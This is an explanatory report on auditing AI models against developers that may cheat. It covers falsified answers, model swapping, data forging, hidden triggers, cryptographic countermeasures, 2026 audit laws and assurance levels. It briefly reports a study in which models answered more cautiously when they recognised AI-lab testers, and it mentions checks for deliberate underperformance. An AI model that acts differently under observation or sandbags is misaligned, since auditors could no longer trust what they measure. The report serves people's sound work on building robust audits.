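# Auditing an AI model whose developer may cheat, without exposing its weights or data

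## What the developer controls and what the auditor can see

In an external audit, a party other than the developer examines an AI model to determine, for instance, whether it treats two groups of loan applicants alike or whether it will help a user build a weapon. The developer is the company that trained the model. It usually also stores the model, runs it on machines it owns or rents, and can change it at any time. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired firm or a university group, and it depends on the developer for nearly everything it looks at. This dependence is an inconvenience when the developer is honest, but a developer that would fail a fair test can cheat by choosing which data to hand over, using a different model to answer the test questions, or editing the records afterwards.

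Research on auditing under these conditions aims to give the auditor a conclusion that holds even if the developer cheats, while letting the developer keep its training data and the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. This research borrows from statistics, cryptography, hardware security and the study of what happens inside neural networks.

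### The Ad Library case

Meta's Ad Library illustrates what a company can do when it sees how outsiders inspect it. The library is a public database where anyone can search by keyword for advertisements on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported the case from internal Meta documents, and its report was republished by Carrier Management (2025) and as Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026). Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent.

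Meta's staff had noticed that the regulators used Ad Library searches as a simple test of how well the company fought scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most in the library, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to one memo, they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement in an interview, Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

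Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the deleted advertisements left Meta's platforms as well as the library, and fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform. The deletions were real, but a regulator who searches for twenty celebrity names wants to learn about all the advertisements, including those that nobody searched for. Once the company has removed the scams from the results for those names, the regulator can learn very little from them about the rest. Meta's teams also wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They did not need to watch individual regulators, because the most popular search terms among all Japanese users were a good enough guide to what regulators would search for.

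Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use this case as a template for AI audits and calculate how few answers a developer must falsify to pass one. Suppose a model approves or refuses loans. The auditor sends it a set of test cases, compares the approval rates of two groups, and passes the model if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. A developer that recognises the test cases can leave the model as it is and falsify some of the answers. Changing one answer in a group of n people moves that group's approval rate by 1/n, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect. If the true gap is d and the smaller group has n_min members, the developer must falsify at least (d − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups and a gap one percentage point above the tolerance,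 the developer must falsify 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

A model can also behave differently depending on who is testing it, without any instruction from its developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks and varied only the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but when that person worked at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

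### What the developer holds

The developer controls the training data, which is the text, images or records from which the model learned, along with any filtering and labelling. It also has the training code, the records of the training run and the finished weights. Customers reach the model through the developer's serving system, the software that receives a request, adds the developer's standing instructions, applies filters, passes the result to a model and sends back an answer. This system decides which model answers each user, so the developer can route an auditor's requests differently from a customer's without changing the weights. The developer also controls the logs of what users asked and what they received, and the machines on which all of this runs.

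Auditors typically get much less. In the setting that Godinot and colleagues analyse, the auditor can only send questions and collect answers, with no access to the model itself, its training data, code or documentation. Arrangements that promise more access have also gone wrong. The same paper lists a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm changed without notice, a research partnership in which the promised data arrived only after repeated delays, and shared data whose errors undermined published academic work. All of these could have happened without any intent to deceive, but an outside auditor would have trouble telling a careless developer from a dishonest one.

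Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. An auditor of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) might want the weights, the developer's internal evaluations, transcripts of its attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and incident reports, but would also need access to staff who can explain what these contain and what is missing from them.

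*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes access from verification. Access is the ability to interact with AI systems, including their internals, and to obtain relevant data without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Verification is the ability to check claims about how a system was developed, what it can do and how safe it is. An auditor can have plenty of access and still be able to verify very little. For example, if an engineer opens a file of weights on the developer's own computer, the auditor can read every number in it without knowing whether the developer uses those weights to answer customers.

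### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors and researchers sort access to a model by how much of its inside the auditor can observe.

With **black-box access**, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only outputs, as an ordinary customer does. An auditor who passes for a customer has an advantage over one with a special account, because the developer does not know which requests to treat differently. But a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so even a very large test can miss a failure that only rare inputs trigger.

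**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each candidate word, the reasoning text the developer normally hides from users, or the numbers one inner layer of the network computed. These can reveal, for example, that a model was close to complying with a request it refused. The developer usually picks the signals and its software reports them, so the auditor has to trust that software too.

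**White-box access** covers the weights and all internals. The auditor can run the model with any input, trace the signal through the layers, calculate which small changes to an input would most change the output, and retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. This allows by far the widest range of tests, but it does not establish whether the model under examination is the one customers use. A black-box auditor posing as a customer may be better placed to check that.

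All three terms describe access to the model, not to training data, records or staff. An auditor may have the weights without the data, or the other way round.

### Why both sides keep secrets

Giving the auditor a copy of everything would reduce many of these difficulties, but developers have reasons to refuse, some of them good.

The most obvious risk of giving an auditor access is that trade secrets will leak. Rivals would most like to have the developer's choice of data, training methods and weights, and an auditing firm may work for several rivals. The weights could also be stolen. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it for other purposes and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Each additional machine that holds a copy gives thieves another place to steal it from. Reuel and colleagues therefore warn that broad access to some AI systems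 may conflict with keeping them secure.

Personal data raise a different objection, because the secrets belong to third parties. Training sets can contain names, medical details and private messages, and logs record what users typed. Even a developer willing to cooperate may have no right to share this data. Reuel and colleagues list privacy-preserving access to datasets as an open problem.

The auditor needs secrecy too, because its audit set (the inputs it uses to test the model) loses much of its value once the developer knows it. The developer can then train the model on those inputs or prepare answers to them, as Meta's staff did with search terms. This also weakens later audits that reuse the same inputs. Secrecy is hard to maintain in ordinary black-box testing because the developer's servers must receive the inputs to respond to them.

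A developer can also use secrecy as an excuse. When Anthropic proposed seating outside evaluators inside the company, it reserved the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information from their findings, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outsider cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects the weights or the company's reputation.

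### Four technical tools

Cryptographers and chip makers have built tools for two parties who distrust each other and don't want to reveal what they hold. Four of these tools come up repeatedly in the work on AI audits.

**Hashes and commitments.** A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, it cannot later pass off other weights as the same file. But an outsider who suspects what a short or predictable file contains can hash the guess and compare. To prevent this, the developer mixes in a long random number r before hashing the file m, publishes c = H(r, m), and keeps r secret until it wants to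 open the file to someone. The published value c is called a commitment. It is binding, because the developer cannot swap the file later, and hiding, because c reveals nothing about the file. It does not show whether the file is the right one, since a developer can commit to a doctored model as easily as to the real one.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let one party convince another that a statement about a secret is true while revealing nothing else. A common illustration uses a colour-blind woman with two balls that look identical to her. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped. A truthful friend can always answer correctly, but a liar has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Cryptographers call this resistance to false claims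 soundness. The woman learns only that the balls differ. In an audit, the secret is the set of weights behind a commitment, and the statement is that these weights, given this input, produce this output. Software rewrites the model's arithmetic as a very long list of equations, and the developer proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all of them. Godinot and colleagues write that cryptographic methods of this sort offer strong guarantees but typically need the developer's active cooperation and may add a great deal of computation.

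**Enclaves and attestation.** An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and even an administrator with full control of the machine should be unable to read or change what is inside. To show a remote auditor that the enclave is genuine and is running the agreed program, the processor hashes the code and data at loading and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and can then let the enclave run secret tests on a secret model. The computation runs much closer to normal speed than it would under a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker's design and keys. It also has to trust that the machine's owner, who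 in an audit is often the developer, has not found a way to tamper with the hardware.

**Secure multi-party computation** lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose Ann holds 7 and Ben holds 5, and they count modulo 100, so that 107 is the same as 7. Ann splits her number into 61 and 46 and gives Ben the 46. Ben splits his into 23 and 82 and gives Ann the 23. Each receives a number that looks random. Ann then adds 61 and 23 to get 84, Ben adds 46 and 82 to get 28, and they add these results to get 12. Multiplying two secret numbers requires more messages between the parties, and a neural network does so many multiplications that the method is slow for large models. In an audit, the developer would put in the weights, the auditor would put in its test questions, and both would learn only the score. The result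 can still reveal information about the inputs. Ann, for example, can subtract her 7 from the sum to find Ben's 5. The protocol also doesn't check what the parties put in, so the auditor needs a commitment or some other check to know that the developer supplied the right weights.

### The audit laws and agreements of 2026

Until recently, most outside audits of AI models were done either with the developer's agreement or by researchers working without its help. In 2026, several governments began to require or promote such audits.

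*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

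The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text from before final passage, applies its audit requirement to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may forbid it to copy or remove them, restrict note-taking and require that the review take place on the developer's premises. The text also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It doesn't prescribe any technical test of the model or set an assurance level, meaning a stated degree of confidence that would include whether the auditor tested for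 deliberate deception. An auditor could satisfy these provisions largely by reading documents that the developer wrote.

California's existing law, Senate Bill 53, asks developers to disclose how they manage risk and gives government bodies a role in checking the developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, traces the New York and Illinois frameworks to this law. In 2026 California added two measures on auditors, which Transparency Coalition summarises in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. The coalition, a campaign group whose members testified on the California measures, also reports that Virginia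 ordered a study of how to license such auditors.

The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself since August 2026. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including access to source code.

The American federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a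 board committee oversee the whole process. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly to work on standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't specify who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both comply with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

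## Stating what the developer could falsify and what the audit must withstand

The laws and agreements of 2026 call for audits but don't specify how much dishonesty an audit should withstand. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). For now, each auditor has to decide for itself, early on, how much dishonesty to plan for, because a test that would catch an honest mistake may be useless against a developer that anticipated it.

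Security engineers write a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. In an audit, the threat model treats the developer as the attacker, without accusing it of cheating. Readers can then see which kinds of cheating the auditor tried to rule out and which it trusted the developer not to do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks in which several participants in a machine-learning project collude, describes an attacker by its objectives, capabilities, knowledge and access to the model and training data. An auditor must also write down the exact claim it is checking.

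### The claim

A developer must make a claim such as "our lending model is fair" more specific before anyone can audit it. For example, an auditor can check the claim that a particular model's approval rates for two groups differ by at most five percentage points, if the developer also specifies which applicants the claim covers and how long it is supposed to hold.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out that most definitions of security for cryptographic audits cover only a fixed audit set, S, and not the population of future applicants, D. Under such a definition, a dishonest developer can prove that the gap on S is below five points even when the gap on D is thirty. They therefore call an audit secure only if passing it means that the model has the audited property on D, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

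A precise claim is also easier to refute. Reuel and colleagues contrast finding out what data went into a model, which is an open-ended investigation, with confirming or refuting that the developer trained a given model on a given dataset.

However, a precise claim may be so narrow that it covers little of what people want to know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They want auditors to audit the whole company and to list the assumptions under which a finding about one system would hold for the rest.

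### Motive, means and knowledge

An auditor can estimate the strength of a developer's motive to cheat by comparing what the developer would gain by passing with what it would lose if caught. In the Ad Library case, Meta wanted to avoid the cost of verifying every advertiser. Similarly, a frontier model's developer would want to avoid losing revenue if a failed audit delayed a launch.

The developer's means of cheating include money, skill and physical control. A developer with enough money can maintain a separate, well-behaved model just for auditors. The developer usually has more skill too, because its engineers built the system. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that any role without one goes unaudited. Physical control matters because many proposed checks rely on a chip to report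 accurately what it computed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the chip's user may be the attacker and can open the machine.

If the auditor can't tell what the developer is capable of, it can assume the worst. Godinot and colleagues assume the developer can change any answers it likes, so their guarantees also cover more limited ways of falsifying answers. But an audit built for the worst case may be too expensive for the case at hand.

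What the developer knows about the tests includes more than the questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers an auditor that has data of its own and so has some idea of how an honest model would answer. A cheating platform needs answers that pass the fairness test and also look plausible to this auditor. If it knew the auditor's expectations, it could aim for both directly. Since it normally doesn't, its best option is to assume that its true model looks plausible and to change as few answers as possible:

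h* = the h in F that minimises d(h, h_p)

Here h_p is the platform's true model, F is the set of models that pass the fairness test, and d counts the answers on which two models differ. The auditor catches the platform if even these minimal changes produce answers outside the range the auditor considers plausible. The auditor should therefore keep both its questions and its expectations secret.

### Who else might help the developer

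*SoK* lists eight roles in a machine-learning project: the owners of the raw data, the firm that assembles it, the supplier of the code, the supplier of the model's architecture, the trainer, the model's owner, the service that runs the model, and the client. One company may fill several of these roles. If different companies fill them, the auditor has to ask which ones would need to cooperate in a fraud. If the developer rents its machines, a cloud company that refuses to take part could make hardware tampering much harder.

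The auditor may also side with the developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's two auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares these evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency's employee balked at giving the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. Friendship can also bias auditors. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends.

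Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a few dishonest auditors can distort the result when many auditors pool their findings. In their experiment, a language model flagged online comments as toxic, and the rates at which it flagged comments about Christians and about Muslims differed by about 23 percentage points. Each auditor tested the model on its own private comments and reported only totals. With 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make the model look fair. They reported many invented harmless comments about the group that the model flagged more often, and nobody could check because nobody saw anyone else's comments.

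To defend against dishonest auditors, Biswas and colleagues spread the audit over many rounds, limit how many results each auditor can contribute per round, and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In their tests, no moderately or very unfair model passed even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, but models close to the threshold were still hard to judge. They assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if those auditors all work for the same developer.

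### A careless firm, a firm that games the test, and a state

A careless developer makes mistakes but doesn't try to hide them. It might update the model halfway through the audit, lose some logs, or hand over a version that customers no longer use. Auditors catch many of these errors through ordinary tests, documents and interviews.

A developer that games a known test wants to sell a model that would fail a fair one. It tunes the model to the questions it expects, or sends the auditor's requests to a different model, but it won't rebuild a processor to cheat. Miles Brundage discussed this in an interview for Lawfare as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software recognised a laboratory test. The auditor needs tests that such a developer can't predict or recognise, and some proof of which model answered them.

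A state-backed developer can do all of this and also alter chips before anyone installs them, build an undeclared data centre, and punish employees who talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, sets out what inspectors would have to do to check compliance by states determined to hide violations. They would have to confirm that the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties, account for all the computing done in known data centres, and establish that there are no hidden ones.

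Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each should eventually be able to expose a violation by itself. They expect that states could get around the three hardware methods until substantial further research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

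An auditor rarely knows in advance which of these developers it is dealing with. If it plans for carelessness and finds nothing wrong, it should say that it assumed the developer was honest.

### How this differs from data poisoning

Computer scientists have long studied a related attack called data poisoning, in which an outsider plants harmful examples in a model's training data, for instance by posting them on websites that the developer is likely to copy. The developer in this attack is the victim, who wants an accurate model and can inspect its own data and weights. Researchers usually assume that the planted examples don't outnumber the clean ones.

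Luck and colleagues point out that the roles are reversed in an audit. The developer is the adversary and may choose every training example, use no clean data at all, or set the weights directly without training. The auditor, who is the defender, may not be allowed to see either the data or the weights.

Defences against poisoning therefore don't protect an auditor from a dishonest developer. A filter that removes suspicious training examples protects a developer that wants it to work, but a dishonest developer can ignore an auditor's request to run it, or run it and then add the examples back. Luck and colleagues' auditor tries to make sure that a model without the required property fails, however the developer produced it, rather than trying to find the bad examples.

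### Eight requirements

Each of the following requirements answers a particular way of cheating.

A developer that can still change its model after seeing the tests will adjust it until it passes, or use different weights for different questions. The developer therefore needs to commit to its weights before the auditor reveals anything. Luck and colleagues describe a common workflow in which the developer receives the audit set before committing to a model, so the commitment only locks in a model already fitted to the test.

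Committing early doesn't help if the developer could guess the tests during training. If the audit uses a public benchmark or reuses an audit set, the developer can choose training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit and misbehaves elsewhere, which is called data forging. The tests must be independent of both the model and its training data.

Even with a fixed model and fresh tests, the developer can edit the answers its servers send back, and in the earlier lending example a couple of edits were enough. The auditor needs evidence that the committed model computed those answers.

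Some claims are about the past, such as the claim that the developer used no medical records in training. A developer can show the auditor a clean dataset after training on another, so Reuel and colleagues stress that inspecting a dataset proves nothing about what went into the model. The auditor has to verify that the declared data and training run produced the weights.

A model can also genuinely pass every ordinary test and still contain a hidden trigger, a planted input pattern that changes its behaviour. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of ordinary inputs, then n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a trigger that appears once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. More tests of the same kind barely help, so the auditor has to search for conditional behaviour in other ways.

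The developer could pass the audit with one model and sell another. It could also keep the same weights but change the rest of the system. According to Brundage and colleagues, changing the standing instructions, filters, access to tools, or rules that route requests among several models can alter a system's risk without any change to the model. The auditor must show that its result applies to the system customers use, and keep checking after the audit ends.

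Frontier developers run many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. A developer can submit the best-behaved of these and not mention the others. To make sure no relevant model is missing, the auditor needs either a way to account for the developer's computing power or employees who are willing to talk.

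The last requirement protects both sides' secrets. A leak of the tests would spoil later audits, and the risk of leaking weights or data gives the developer grounds to refuse access. Even modest access can reveal details of a model. According to Reuel and colleagues, researchers have worked out the width of a commercial model's internal layers from the scores it gives to candidate words. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

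| Requirement | Manipulation it answers | Evidence the auditor can seek |
|---|---|---|
| The model is fixed before testing | Adjusting or swapping the weights after seeing the tests | A commitment to the weights, published before any test is revealed |
| The tests are independent of the model and its data | Training on expected questions; data forging | Fresh, secret tests chosen after the commitment |
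| The computation is done as claimed | Editing answers or scores | A zero-knowledge proof, or attestation from an enclave |
| The training record is true | Showing one dataset and training on another | Proof of training that links the declared data and run to the weights |
| Conditional behaviour is searched for | Planting a hidden trigger | Examination of the model's internals; targeted attempts to provoke the behaviour |
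| The tested model is the deployed one | Switching models, filters or settings after the audit | Checks on live answers; continuous monitoring |
| No relevant model is left out | Submitting only the best-behaved model | Accounting for computing power; inspections; whistleblowers |
| Secrets stay protected | Stealing the tests; using confidentiality as a pretext for refusal | Proofs, enclaves, secure multi-party computation; supervised access on site |

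An audit can meet one of these requirements perfectly and still fail. A flawless proof of how the committed model answered is little help to customers who use a different model. Which requirements apply also depends on the model and the claim. If the weights are already public, the developer doesn't need to hide them, and an auditor checking only a claim about lending decisions may not need the training record.

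### The four AI Assurance Levels

Most audits won't meet all eight requirements, so readers need to know how thorough a given audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose classifying audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds access, time and methods to the one below.

An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of it, see their reasoning text and word probabilities, and turn off some safety filters. The auditor also runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, tries to provoke bad behaviour, reads the company's documents and interviews key staff. The audit can reveal obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, and capabilities that show up under standard testing. It can't detect capabilities that take unusual skill to bring out, undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment, because the auditor largely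 relies on what the company tells it.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets grey-box access to the main systems, samples of the training logs, part of the training data, and interviews across several departments. It repeats some of the company's evaluations, checks whether the model is deliberately underperforming, and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. It can catch negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, and practices that differ from policy. It can still miss undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in anything it didn't sample.

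AAL-3 gives auditors white-box access to all of a company's models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. Several auditors work with the company for years, someone else pays them, and automated monitoring tracks the company's models and computing use. The auditors should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the computing records are good enough. Their conclusions still depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent, so tampered hardware or collusion among several parties could defeat the audit.

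AAL-4 removes much of that remaining trust. Independent teams inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, use logs that show any alteration, and pay employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level to uncover even fairly small secret training runs by a well-funded adversary, and suggest it for verifying agreements between the United States and China. AAL-4 could still miss an entirely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic method.

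| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable; early pilots completed |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt, significant investment |
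| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt, significant investment |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible.

Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to address deliberate deception. At the lower levels, the company has a lot of influence over what the auditor sees, and the auditor assumes it isn't using that influence to mislead. An AAL-2 auditor may catch a clumsy lie, but is unlikely to discover a second set of systems by carefully studying the ones the company shows. The higher levels let the auditor look anywhere and compare the company's account with evidence that is harder to fake, such as total computing use.

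The assurance levels describe confidence in a whole company, but a narrower claim may need much less. An auditor could use a commitment, fresh tests and a sound proof to establish that one model meets an accuracy threshold, even if the developer is dishonest, without years of access to its offices. That result would not cover the developer's other models. A report should therefore state both its assurance level and the kinds of cheating that each finding can withstand.

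Lower levels make sense when a mistaken audit would do little harm. For a system that sorts customer emails, ruling out fraud at several million dollars a year would probably cost more than the fraud. Higher levels also take up scarce experts' time and expose more secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They see a case for the higher levels where the risks are more serious or companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

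Scholl doubts that a market will make this choice well, because companies that pay for their own audits will favour auditors who are quick and cheap. A developer with something to hide has the most to gain from a low assurance level, so a regulator would do better to set the level itself.

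## Choosing tests the developer can neither prepare for nor answer falsely

A developer can cheat after receiving a test, by sending back answers that its model didn't give. It can also cheat in advance, by training the model to behave well on the questions the developer expects and badly on all others. The auditor needs a separate defence for each, because checking for false answers won't catch a specially trained model, whose answers are genuine. Most of the research concerns simple models that answer yes or no, such as a lending model, for which an auditor can calculate how many answers a cheating developer has to change.

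### How many answers a developer must falsify

The usual fairness measure in this research is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

d = (approvals in group 1) / n_1 − (approvals in group 0) / n_0

Here n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of people in the two groups. In the earlier lending example, the developer had to change at least (|d| − ε) × n_min answers, where ε is the auditor's tolerance and n_min is the size of the smaller group. With 400 applicants split evenly, the developer could hide an excess of 0.01 over the tolerance by changing two answers.

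Uneven groups make cheating easier. If the smaller group has only 40 of the 400 applicants, changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 2.5 percentage points. The developer can then hide an excess of ten points by changing four answers, rather than the 20 needed when the groups are equal in size.

An auditor can calculate the parity gap without knowing which applicants would have repaid their loans. This saves the auditor from collecting correct answers, but it also means that a false answer doesn't look wrong.

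### Check queries

To detect false answers, the auditor needs some questions for which it already knows the model's answer. These are known as check queries, or canaries in Godinot and colleagues' terminology. The auditor can get the expected answers by paying people to label the cases, or by putting the same questions to the developer's public service as an ordinary customer. The public service gives better evidence, because a developer can attribute a disagreement with a human labeller to model error but can't as easily explain why an auditor and a customer got different answers to the same question.

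Suppose the developer changes m of the n answers in the audit set, and the auditor has hidden k check queries among them. Each check query has a chance m/n of being among the changed answers, if the developer doesn't recognise it. Let q be the probability that the developer fails to recognise it. One check query then exposes the fraud with probability qm/n, and all k of them miss it with probability (1 − qm/n)^k, so

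P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If the developer changes two of 400 answers and can't recognise any of the 20 check queries (q = 1), the chance of catching the fraud is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 per cent. If it recognises one check query in five, the chance drops to 7.7 per cent. If it changes 20 answers and recognises none of the check queries, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

More check queries help, but detecting a small fraud takes a great many. The formula treats the check queries as independent draws. If they are all different, an exact count shows that an auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fraud that changes two of 400 answers must already know the right answers to 311 of the questions, which leaves little need to ask the developer.

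### Knowledge the developer doesn't have

Even without check queries, the auditor can compare the answers with its expectations of an honest model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* calls these expectations the auditor's prior, defined as the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect to find, given what it knows about the task.

Suppose the auditor has repayment records for the 400 applicants and expects a competent lender's model to be wrong about 15 per cent of them, or 60 people. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about seven, so two false answers would be too few to detect. But hiding an excess gap of 20 percentage points between two equally sized groups takes 40 false answers. If most of these turn correct decisions into wrong ones, the number of errors rises towards 100, which no competent lender's model would produce.

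This check works only if the developer doesn't have the records. A developer that knows who repaid can find where its model was wrong and change those answers first, which narrows the gap and makes the model look more accurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* therefore warns regulators not to rely on public priors, such as a public dataset. The auditor's expectations must also be close to the truth. Otherwise, the auditor will either accuse honest developers or have to accept such a wide range of answers that cheats pass too.

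### Hiding the audit set among other questions

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol, R2esPIR, that stops the developer from learning which questions the audit uses. The developer answers a large candidate set of questions, and the auditor secretly reads the answers to a smaller audit set chosen from it. To cheat, the developer has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set.

In the protocol, the two parties first agree on the candidate set. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for changes. The developer then runs its model on every case in the set and stores the answers in a table. Finally, the auditor picks its audit set at random from the candidates, looks up their answers in the table, and calculates the parity gap.

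The secrecy comes from private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry of a database without revealing to its owner which entry it was. Suppose the developer's table holds four answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts each of the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, where the 1 marks the entry it wants, and sends them to the developer. They are encrypted homomorphically, which means the developer can add them, and multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them. All four look random to the developer, which multiplies each by the answer in the same position and adds the results. Every answer except the third is multiplied by zero, so the total is the third answer, in encrypted form, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

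R2esPIR uses a version of this method, VeriSimplePIR, in which the developer first sends the auditor a commitment to the whole table. The auditor can check every reply against this commitment, so the developer can't alter the table during the audit.

Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes are enough for the developer to pass with probability at least 1 − α:

m = (|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/α) / n_min)) × N_min, rounded up

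Here d_C is the true gap on the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, and n_min is its size in the audit set. Unlike in an ordinary audit, the developer has to correct the gap over N_min people, not just n_min, and add a safety margin, the square-root term. It needs the margin because it doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw, and an unlucky sample could show a larger gap than the whole table.

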